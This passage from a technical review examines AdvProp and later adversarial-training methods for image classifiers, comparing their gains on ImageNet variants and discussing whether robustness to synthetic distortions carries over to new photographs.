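| Test set | *Fast AdvProp* | Wu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Herrmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 → 77.0 | 76.1 → 77.4 | 76.1 → 77.6 | 76.7 → 77.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 58.5 → 52.0 | 76.7 → 70.7 | 76.7 → 70.5 | 74.9 → 66.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.8 → 12.0 | 7.4 → 9.0 | 7.4 → 8.0 | 6.4 → 8.1 |
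| ImageNet-R | 36.3 → 42.3 | – | 36.2 → 38.8 | 36.2 → 41.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | – | 24.1 → 18.0 | 24.1 → 25.5 | 23.4 → 27.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | – | – | 63.2 → 65.5 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| ObjectNet | – | – | – | 26.5 → 27.8 |
| ImageNet-A | – | – | 0.0 → 4.3 | 4.5 → 6.0 |

The basic result holds up, since all four teams found gains on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. The gains on new photographs are real but small, at 1.3 to 2.3 points on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The rise from zero on ImageNet-A means little, because that set contains only photographs that one particular ResNet-50 got wrong. A vanilla ResNet-50 that Herrmann and colleagues trained from scratch scores 4.5% on it.

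*Fast AdvProp* labels its ImageNet-C figures as mCE, but they are probably plain error rates. A ResNet-50 of that accuracy normally has an mCE near 76, not 58.5. Mao and colleagues report 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C for their vanilla ResNet-50, which is an error rate of 60.8% and much closer to 58.5. If so, the 6.5-point improvement in *Fast AdvProp* corresponds to about 8 points of mCE, close to what Herrmann and colleagues found.

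The other odd result is the drop in ImageNet-Sketch accuracy in Wu and colleagues' test. Two other teams found an increase, so the drop may be specific to the network Wu and colleagues used.

Attack strength may explain much of the remaining spread. In *Fast AdvProp*, a one-step attack gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the usual five steps (77.5% against 77.0%), but it improved accuracy less on ImageNet-R (39.5% against 42.3%) and Stylized-ImageNet (8.6% against 12.0%). The one-step scores are close to those of Mao and colleagues. Evidently, the attack that works best for ordinary photographs is not the best for distorted images and artwork.

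Wu and colleagues also tested other training methods on the shifted test sets, a comparison the AdvProp paper lacks. AugMix, which blends several ordinary edits of the same image, reached an mCE of 68.4 and 11.2% accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. Both are better than AdvProp's 70.7 and 9.0%, and AugMix uses no adversarial images. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.6%, more than AdvProp did, but lowered Stylized-ImageNet accuracy from 7.4% to 5.3%. So AdvProp does more than reduce overfitting, but at least on a ResNet-50, a good set of ordinary edits can improve performance on distorted images as much as AdvProp does.

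AdvProp did worse when the same team tested it outside ImageNet, and its gains mostly failed to carry over to new scenes. They trained networks to label every pixel of computer-generated street scenes, using one combination of road and weather, then tested them on nine others. They repeated this with a second training scene. AdvProp gave the best scores on the scene used for training, but compared with vanilla training it lowered 12 of the 18 scores on other scenes, raised four and left two unchanged. Wu and colleagues ran AdvProp as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully.

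### Cutting the cost

AdvProp's seven passes per image add up to $7N$ for an epoch with $N$ images. *Fast AdvProp* matches the cost of vanilla training through three changes:

1. Use a one-step attack, which reduces the cost to $3N$.
2. Attack only 20% of the images and use the other 80% clean. In a batch of 100, the clean images need 80 passes and the attacked ones 40, so an epoch costs $1.2N$.
3. Train for 87 epochs instead of 105.

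The method also uses the attack's first pass to train the network. The attack starts by adding random noise to an image and computing how each pixel affects the loss. The same pass can also compute how each weight affects the loss, so the network learns from the noisy image without an extra pass.

With this reuse, training accuracy initially reached 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones, although adversarial images should be harder. The attack and the training used the same batch of images, so batch normalisation leaked information about the labels to the network. Shuffling the adversarial images between processors stopped the leak.

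Two further corrections restore the balance between clean and adversarial images. Each attacked image enters training twice, once with noise and once with the finished perturbation, so *Fast AdvProp* gives each version half weight. It also rescales the gradients so that the main batch-norm layers, which learn from 80% of the images, the auxiliary ones, which learn from 20%, and the shared weights, which learn from all of them, learn at similar speeds. ResNet-50 scored 76.53% with both corrections, compared with 76.20% without either and 76.20% with vanilla training.

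The method that needs less compute keeps only part of the benefit. With ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on ImageNet, 0.5 on Stylized-ImageNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-R, while the ImageNet-C error fell by 2.1 points. Mao and colleagues report nearly the same accuracies for this method. With ResNet-152, accuracy on the same three test sets rose by 0.3, 1.9 and 1.5 points, and the ImageNet-C error fell by 2.5 points. ResNet-101 gained nothing on ImageNet, but its ImageNet-C error still fell by 3.0 points, so better accuracy on clean images cannot explain that drop.

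A failed attempt to shorten AdvProp training gives even clearer evidence of this kind. In *Fast AdvProp*, a ResNet-152 trained with full AdvProp for only 15 epochs reached 69.0% accuracy on ImageNet, more than nine points below vanilla training. It still scored 13.2% on Stylized-ImageNet, against 10.5% for vanilla training. Adversarial images made this network better at recognising objects without their usual texture, even though it was worse at recognising ordinary photographs. It was also worse on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so the advantage was narrow.

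### Larger changes with more structure

Vision transformers (ViTs) have largely replaced convolutional networks in this research. They use layer normalisation, so they have no batch-norm layers to duplicate. Herrmann and colleagues designed Pyramid Adversarial Training for ViTs.

An attack on single pixels must stay small, because a large one can destroy the object in the picture. A change in brightness can be large and leave the object easy to recognise. The pyramid attack combines both types of change:

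$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s \in \{32,\,16,\,1\}} m_s\,\delta_s\Big), \qquad m_{32}=20,\; m_{16}=10,\; m_1=1$$

At scale $s$, every pixel in an $s$ by $s$ square receives the same change in each colour channel. Each $\delta_s$ can reach 6 brightness levels out of 256 before it is multiplied, so the attack can shift a whole 32-pixel square by up to 120 levels, a 16-pixel square by 60 and a single pixel by 6. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 of the largest squares, so the big changes are coarse, like patches of light and shade. PGD optimises all three layers together to push the network towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

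Herrmann and colleagues replace the auxiliary batch norm with matched Dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Researchers usually disable it for adversarial images, so clean images train only part of the network while adversarial images train all of it. Herrmann and colleagues instead switch off the same parts for a clean image, for the attack on it and for the resulting adversarial image. They do the same with stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random.

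Without matching, the usual trade-off returned, and the pyramid-trained network became more accurate on artwork and stylised images but less accurate on photographs. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 52.3% on ImageNet-R and from 19.1% to 22.3% on Stylized-ImageNet, but fell from 81.7% to 79.4% on ImageNet and from 23.0% to 14.1% on ImageNet-A.

In their main experiments, Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer with 16-pixel patches, on standard ImageNet. Their baseline already includes strong ordinary augmentation. The middle column below shows results for AdvProp's pixel attack with matched Dropout.

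| Test set | Baseline | Pixel attack | Pyramid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| ObjectNet | 29.3 | 30.1 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.5 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 52.5 | 47.7 | 45.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.0 | 18.3 | 19.1 |

The pyramid attack helps on every set. The pixel attack alone provides 64% to 89% of that gain on the last four sets, which contain artwork or edited images, but only 22% to 39% on the four sets of ordinary photographs. Most of the gain on photographs therefore comes from the coarse changes that AdvProp lacks.

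The same split is sharper for MLP-Mixer, another patch-based network. The pixel attack lowered its accuracy by about one point on each of the four photographic sets, but raised it by 5.9 points on ImageNet-R and 5.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. The pyramid attack improved all eight scores. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied AdvProp to a ViT-B/16. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, rose slightly on ImageNetV2, and rose by 2.5 to 4.1 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. On ResNet-50, the pyramid attack was barely better than the pixel attack.

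These gains depend on searching for damaging changes to the image, and random noise does not produce them. When Herrmann and colleagues replaced the pyramid attack with random changes of the same form, ViT-B/16 scored 80.1% on ImageNet and 11.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, and its mCE did not change.

The benefit also holds with a larger training set. Herrmann and colleagues pre-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many images, and used the attack only during pre-training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pyramid version beat its baseline by 0.9 points on ImageNet, 1.5 on ImageNetV2, 2.7 on ObjectNet, 6.7 on ImageNet-A and 6.4 on Stylized-ImageNet.

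Outside support for pyramid adversarial training is mixed. Mao and colleagues report scores for a pyramid-trained ViT-B/16 that nearly match the original ones, including 81.7% on ImageNet and an mCE of 45.0, but they may have tested the same network rather than trained a new one. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method can take seven times as much computation as standard training. It replaces the separate attack on each image with one pattern for the whole dataset, updated throughout training. In one set-up, a one-step version of the original method gained only 0.62 points on ImageNet, while the shared pattern gained 1.97. With a different augmentation recipe, the shared pattern gained at most 0.44 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training.

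### Changing visual words instead of pixels

Mao and colleagues observed that adversarial training often improves language models' accuracy on ordinary text. They suspected this is because text consists of separate symbols, so an adversarial sentence resembles a typing error a person might make. An adversarial image, by contrast, contains a fine pattern of noise that no camera would produce. Their method, Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), therefore turns images into symbols too.

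DAT relies on VQGAN, an image generator with a vocabulary of 16,384 "visual words". VQGAN divides a 224-pixel image into a 28 by 28 grid, assigns the nearest word to each cell and redraws the image from those words. One training step works like this:

1. Redraw the image with VQGAN.
2. Compute how each pixel of the redrawn image affects the classifier's loss.
3. Add a small change to the original image in the direction that raises the loss.
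4. Redraw the changed image with VQGAN. About 3.8% of the words, or 30 of the 784, now differ.
5. Train the classifier on the result.

DAT uses no auxiliary batch norm or substitute for it. Mao and colleagues argue that it needs neither because its adversarial images stay close to clean ones. They measured the distance from clean images using FID, a standard score for generated pictures, and found 14.65 for DAT's images and 65.18 for those from pixel attacks. This fits the original explanation of AdvProp, in which mismatched distributions cause the harm. It does not rule out the rival explanation based on separate scales and shifts, since milder images may also be an easier second task.

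Mao and colleagues tested DAT on three networks. One of these, a ViT-Huge, had been pretrained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images, and they used DAT only when fine-tuning it. The classifiers were trained only on ImageNet, but the main VQGAN was trained on OpenImages, a separate dataset.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 → 76.5 | 79.9 → 81.5 | 86.9 → 87.0 |
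| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 → 65.0 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 78.5 → 78.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 → 4.4 | 19.0 → 30.2 | 68.2 → 68.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 → 41.9 | 39.5 → 47.3 | 64.1 → 65.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 → 27.3 | 29.2 → 34.8 | 49.1 → 50.0 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.7 → 74.2 | 54.5 → 44.7 | 33.9 → 31.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4 → 10.8 | 16.6 → 23.1 | 26.4 → 32.8 |

ViT-B/16 gains 11 points on ImageNet-A, twice the gain from the pyramid attack. For the much stronger ViT-Huge, the gains on photographs shrink to 0.1 to 0.7 points, but the gain on Stylized-ImageNet is still 6.4 points.

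Much of DAT's benefit on ResNet-50 does not depend on the attack. When Mao and colleagues swapped 3.8% of the visual words at random instead, the model achieved between 65% and 85% of DAT's gains on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. Redrawing images with some visual words swapped is therefore a useful augmentation by itself, and choosing the swaps adversarially adds a smaller amount. In the pyramid experiments, by contrast, random changes did almost nothing for Stylized-ImageNet or ImageNet-C. DAT takes 3.5 times as much computation as standard training, and all these DAT figures come from the team that devised the method.

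### Attacking feature statistics

Style transfer works partly by changing the mean and variance of a network's internal features. Wu and colleagues reasoned that an attack on those statistics would imitate the most damaging change of style. Their method, AdvBN, alters each internal feature $f$ with batch mean $\mu$ as follows:

$$f_{\text{adv}} = \delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu) + \delta_\mu\,\mu$$

Both multipliers start at 1, which leaves the feature unchanged. PGD then moves them in the direction that raises the loss, by at most 1.1 in the standard setting. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a value of 3 at some point in the image. With $\delta_\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta_\mu = 1.5$, the value becomes 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5. The attack makes the same kind of change everywhere in the image, so it alters colour and texture more than layout.

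Wu and colleagues began with an ordinary ResNet-50, inserted the attack after an early stage and fine-tuned the later layers on ImageNet for 20 epochs. They kept AdvProp's auxiliary batch norm for the altered features. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.0% and mCE fell from 76.7 to 72.7. Accuracy on photographs with Instagram filters rose from 67.2% to 69.5%. The reported scores rose from 24.1% to 27.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 7.4% to 11.9% on Stylized-ImageNet.

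Those last two scores need a correction because Wu and colleagues used the auxiliary layers at test time for these two sets alone, reasoning that the images are far from ordinary photographs. AdvProp always discards its auxiliary layers. With the main layers, the scores are 26.4% and 9.0%, so the gain on Stylized-ImageNet drops from 4.5 points to 1.6. Choosing layers by test set requires knowing in advance what kind of images the model will be given.

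Wu and colleagues did not report results on new photographs such as ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so their only evidence about AdvBN on natural shifts comes from sketches. However, AdvBN beat the baseline on all 18 unfamiliar combinations in the street scenes where AdvProp struggled.

*Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition* (2021) perturbs the features themselves as well as mixing in adversarial statistics, and reports gains in classification, object detection and segmentation. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) applies similar adversarial changes to microscope images of cells, where the unwanted "style" comes from differences between laboratory batches. It also constrains the geometry of the features, because a loosely controlled attack can make the features collapse.

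### Adversarial training on web-scale data

The largest recent projects train on adversarial images to make models resist attacks and use no separate clean batch, so they are not adversarial-distribution training in AdvProp's sense.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Their method, AdvXL, reduces computation by training first on 112-pixel images with a one-step attack, then briefly on 224-pixel images with a three-step attack. The network classified 71.0% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with $\epsilon = 4$, beating the previous record by 11.4 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* later reached 71.54%. Both results measure resistance to attack and provide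 little evidence about accuracy on shifted test sets.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) do report such scores in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a version of CLIP, called ΔCLIP, using adversarial images from DataComp-1B throughout training. CLIP learns to match images with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The table compares ΔCLIP with two ordinary CLIP models. None of the three was trained specifically on ImageNet labels.

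| Test set | ΔCLIP (DataComp-1B) | OpenAI CLIP (400 million private pairs) | OpenCLIP (LAION-400M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 65.4 |
| ObjectNet | 63.3 | 71.7 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.1 | 77.5 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 91.3 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 61.0 | 59.6 |

ΔCLIP leads on artwork but trails OpenAI's model on photographs, including by 31 points on ImageNet-A. This resembles the split among smaller networks, but the comparison cannot establish the cause because ΔCLIP is larger than the other two models and learned from different images and partly machine-written captions. The paper also doesn't include a version of the same network trained on the same data without adversarial training.

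Networks that start from the same CLIP model allow a cleaner comparison. FARE briefly fine-tunes OpenAI's CLIP on adversarial versions of ImageNet images. Its milder version lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point on ImageNet and barely changed it on ImageNet-Sketch, but accuracy fell from 68.9% to 53.4% on ObjectNet and from 70.8% to 40.6% on ImageNet-A. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review, also notes that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some shifted test sets. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits the network to that dataset, and that adversarial training on more varied images from the start avoids this. ΔCLIP's scores are consistent with that explanation, but confirming it would require a comparison with the same model trained without adversarial images.

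## The case that the gains do not carry over to new photographs

AdvProp and its successors gained more on artwork and edited images than on new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that most robustness methods share this limit, having found "little to no transfer of robustness from current synthetic to natural distribution shift". They also argue that networks often score higher on new photographs only because they have become more accurate in general. If they are right, AdvProp's ImageNet-C results are weak evidence of how its networks will handle photographs from a new source.

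### The testbed

Taori and colleagues collected 204 trained ImageNet models and ran them under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Of these models, 78 are standard networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that were not designed specifically for robustness. Another 86, including the AdvProp networks B0 to B8, use methods meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or a modified architecture. Most of the remaining models were trained on far more data than standard ImageNet contains.

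The synthetic conditions include 38 corruption settings, Stylized-ImageNet and four PGD attacks. The natural ones include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues run two tests on the video frames. In the easier test, a network classifies one "anchor" frame from each clip. In the harder one, it must also classify up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and a mistake on any of them counts as a failure.

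### Effective and relative robustness

Among the standard networks, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00) and ObjectNet accuracy nearly as well ($r^2$ = 0.95). A method that raises ImageNet accuracy will therefore normally raise accuracy on these sets too, even if it does nothing special for robustness. The increase is steepest on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises by at least eight points for each extra point on ImageNet among networks better than ResNet-50.

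Taori and colleagues give the example of two networks. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The 90% network wins on the shifted set by one point, but it loses 14 points to the shift and its rival loses only five. To separate robustness from accuracy, they define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

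$\text{acc}_1$ is a network's accuracy on the standard set, and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted set. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard network with the same $\text{acc}_1$. To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fit a straight line to the standard networks alone, and convert the line's predictions back to accuracies. Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

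Effective robustness can be high for a network that is worse on both test sets, so they add relative robustness. For a network $f$ and a version $f'$ trained with some robustness method, it is

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method should score above zero on both measures. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fitted line predicts log-odds 0.6 lower on a shifted test set than on the standard one. A network with 80% standard accuracy has log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.79, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 68.7% on the shifted set.

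| Network | Standard set | Shifted set | Expected on shifted set | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0.0 | – |
| With method A | 85.0 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| With method B | 70.0 | 62.0 | 56.2 | 5.8 | −6.7 |

Method A adds 7.8 points on the shifted set, but any network whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% would gain 7.0 of those points. With method B, the network loses less accuracy under the shift, but nobody would choose it over the original. Ordinary adversarial training often resembles method B. On the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained networks have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions have an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

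The measure is reliable only if the fitted line is. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found similarly precise trends on several other datasets, which supports the approach, but it also describes distribution shifts where the trend is irregular or absent. The line for ImageNetV2, at least, is about as reliable as such lines get.

### How well synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness

Taori and colleagues then asked whether models with high effective robustness on edited images also have it on natural shifts. They left out the standard models, which define the baseline. The correlation between the two would be 1 if effective robustness on edited images perfectly predicted effective robustness on natural shifts, and 0 if it did not predict it at all.

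| Natural test | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with robustness to PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |

(The figures for neighbouring frames come from a separate calculation in the same paper, which gives slightly different values for the other tests.)

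A correlation of 0.24 means that corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Performance on Stylized-ImageNet, where AdvProp also did well, is not a much better predictor. Its correlation with effective robustness is 0.32 for ImageNetV2 and 0.24 for ObjectNet.

Video frames are an exception. The high correlations for neighbouring frames make sense, because consecutive frames differ by small changes that a person barely notices, much as an adversarial example differs from its original. The link with anchor frames is harder to explain, and Taori and colleagues do not explain it. Blur and compression in the videos may be part of the reason. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, with an effective robustness of 5.4, but had no advantage on ImageNetV2.

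Results on some single corruptions predict results on ImageNetV2 better than the average over all corruptions does. For brightness, the correlation reaches 0.56 when measured with the published ImageNet-C files. But training a ResNet-50 on brightened images barely changed its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which was −0.28, compared with −0.36 for the baseline. Similarly, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only one point when the saturation of test images changed, whereas an ordinary network lost 12. On video frames, however, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

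These correlations pool very different methods, from training on a single corruption to defences that greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. They show that a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of accuracy on new photographs, but a particular method could still improve both. The testbed includes AdvProp networks, so their results can be checked directly.

### AdvProp on ImageNetV2

The table compares EfficientNets with and without AdvProp. The versions in the last two columns both use AutoAugment, so the difference between them is the effect of AdvProp. Effective robustness is in percentage points.

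| Network | ImageNet accuracy, AutoAugment → AdvProp | Effective robustness, basic training | With AutoAugment | With AutoAugment and AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 78.72 → 78.54 | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| B2 | 79.78 → 79.74 | −0.39 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| B3 | 81.05 → 81.09 | −0.48 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| B4 | 82.55 → 82.69 | −0.64 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| B5 | 83.63 → 84.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| B6 | 84.13 → 84.76 | – | 0.14 | 0.75 |
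| B7 | 84.33 → 85.09 | – | 0.32 | 0.66 |

AdvProp raises B7's effective robustness from 0.32 to 0.66 points but lowers B2's from 0.17 to −0.25. Averaged over the seven networks, it raises effective robustness by 0.14 points. By contrast, it raises B7's average accuracy on corrupted images by about six points.

Differences this small are hard to tell from chance. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs, so if a network's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.4 points because of sampling error. Two networks tested on the same photographs share some of that error, which makes the comparison between them more precise, but 0.34 points is still weak evidence. Standard networks also deviate from the line by more than this. GoogLeNet, an early design with no robustness method, has an effective robustness of 1.01, and Wide ResNet-101 has −0.87.

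AdvProp probably helps large networks slightly. It does better for all five networks from B3 to B7, and the largest networks also gained most in Xie and colleagues' tests. Half a point is also less trivial than it looks, since even the models trained on a billion Instagram photographs reach only about 1.5 points.

On ImageNetV2, adding AutoAugment's ordinary image edits to basic training raised the effective robustness of the smaller networks, B1 to B5, by 0.45 points on average. Adding AdvProp's adversarial images on top of that raised it by only another 0.01 points.

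This does not rule out the claim about richer representations. A network with better features might improve on both old and new photographs, as better architectures do, and so move up along the line without rising above it. But the gain on ImageNetV2 would then be predictable from the modest gain on ordinary ImageNet, so it would add no evidence of its own.

### Paintings, sketches and other renditions

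The strongest evidence for AdvProp in the testbed comes from ImageNet-R, a set of images of paintings, toys and embroideries. An AdvProp network scored 57.8%, the best result of any model trained without extra data. The fitted line predicts about 50.3% for a network with the same ordinary accuracy, so its effective robustness is 7.5 points, ten times the best AdvProp figure on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R is a natural shift, so training on adversarial images can help with more than synthetic distortions.

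Other methods gained more. DeepAugment, which creates training images by distorting the inner workings of an image-to-image network, reached 11.2 points when combined with AugMix. A feature-denoising network trained on PGD attacks reached 22.7. Its relative robustness was 5.7, so it improved on renditions despite being less accurate on photographs. AdvProp had the highest absolute score partly because it started from EfficientNet, a stronger network than the ones used with DeepAugment.

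*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared normally and adversarially trained versions of the same networks on a wider range of tests. It used ordinary adversarial training with $\epsilon = 4$, which is harsher than AdvProp because it has no separate clean images. The table shows the results for Swin-B, a vision transformer. Adversarial training lowers its ImageNet accuracy, so the last column gives the range for three normally trained networks (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201) that are about as accurate as the adversarially trained Swin-B.

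| Test set | Swin-B, normal | Swin-B, adversarial | Normal networks of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4 | 76.8 | 77.3–77.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.3 | 64.5 | 65.2–65.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.5 | 15.5 | 17.8–19.1 |
| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | 20.2 | 11.8 | 13.4–14.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.8 | 13.1 | 4.1–5.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 53.5 | 38.7–40.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.4 | 39.3 | 26.4–28.1 |
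| Stylized-ImageNet | 17.9 | 22.7 | 9.1–11.3 |

On renditions, sketches and stylised images, the adversarially trained Swin-B beats its normally trained counterpart, and it beats networks of similar accuracy by more than ten points. On ImageNetV2 it does about as well as its ordinary accuracy would predict, and on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V it does slightly worse than that. ImageNet-A is an exception in the last column, but its photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which puts a ResNet-101 at a disadvantage. The adversarially trained Swin-B scores nearly 23 points lower on ImageNet-A than its normally trained counterpart.

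The kinds of detail that networks use probably explain this split. Liu and colleagues blurred images by increasing amounts and found that adversarially trained networks needed less fine detail to classify them correctly. A painting or a sketch keeps the outline of an object but changes its fine texture, so a network that relies less on fine detail has an advantage. ObjectNet photographs keep the normal texture but show objects at unusual angles and in unusual surroundings, such as a chair lying on a bed. Learning to ignore tiny changes in pixel values does not teach a network to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles.

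### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training may also make networks worse at recognizing objects in unusual surroundings. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that this training makes networks rely more on spurious features. These are cues that tend to appear with an object but aren't part of it, such as water behind a duck.

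They first derive the effect for a simple linear model, in which some inputs are core features and others are spurious. For an attack of size $\epsilon$, the loss that adversarial training minimises works out as

$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the model's error on clean data, $\theta$ holds its weights, and $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$ are constants. The term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest that an attacker can push a prediction. How $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the weights depends on the type of attack.

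Suppose a core feature and a background feature always agree. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, with the same clean predictions. An $L_2$ attack limits the total squared change to the input, so $\|\theta\|_q$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. This is 1 if the model uses only the core feature and 0.71 if it uses both, so using the background as well reduces how far the attack can shift the model's output by 29%.

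An $L_\infty$ attack, the kind AdvProp uses, limits the change to each input separately. $\|\theta\|_q$ is then the sum of the weights, which is 1 whether or not the model uses the background, so the background gives no protection. But if the background feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect as 0.5 did, the sum drops to 0.67, and training again favors using the background.

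Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained networks, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained with $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks of five strengths. One test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad classes onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network depends on the background matching the object. When the backgrounds were random instead of same-class, a normal ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the one trained with the strongest $L_2$ attack lost 18.9%. The gap was larger than the normal network's for nine of the ten $L_2$ networks, but only for five of the ten $L_\infty$ networks.

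They found the same difference on Waterbirds, a two-class task with land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds are in their usual habitat. Putting birds in the wrong habitat hurt all ten $L_2$ networks and six of the ten $L_\infty$ networks more than it hurt the normal ones.

Moayeri and colleagues' evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. They divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found a lower ratio after adversarial training, while the ratio for ImageNet-C hardly changed. They reason that noise and blur degrade both object and background but keep familiar pairings, such as a duck on a pond, whereas ObjectNet breaks them. But the ObjectNet ratio is also lower for less accurate networks with normal training. In Liu and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowered ResNet-152's accuracy from 78.2%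 to 72.4% on ImageNet and from 20.0% to 13.0% on ObjectNet. VGG-19, an older network with normal training, scores 72.2% on ImageNet and 13.4% on ObjectNet. Most of the drop on ObjectNet is therefore what one would expect from any network that lost that much accuracy on ImageNet.

The background finding may not apply to AdvProp. Moayeri and colleagues did not test AdvProp networks, and the effect was inconsistent for $L_\infty$ attacks. $L_\infty$ training at $\epsilon = 4$ also lowered their ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 63.9%, whereas AdvProp raises ImageNet accuracy.

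More recent theory also suggests that training on adversarial images can either help or hurt. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained one classifier on clean data, used it to create adversarial examples, and trained a second classifier on those. When the spurious cue agreed with the label only moderately often, $L_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier rely on it less. When the cue nearly always agreed, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. Otherwise, the trade-off that Moayeri and colleagues described remained in many cases. Wang and colleagues used artificial data with two features, so it is unclear which case ordinary photographs resemble.

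### Whether the 2020 finding still holds

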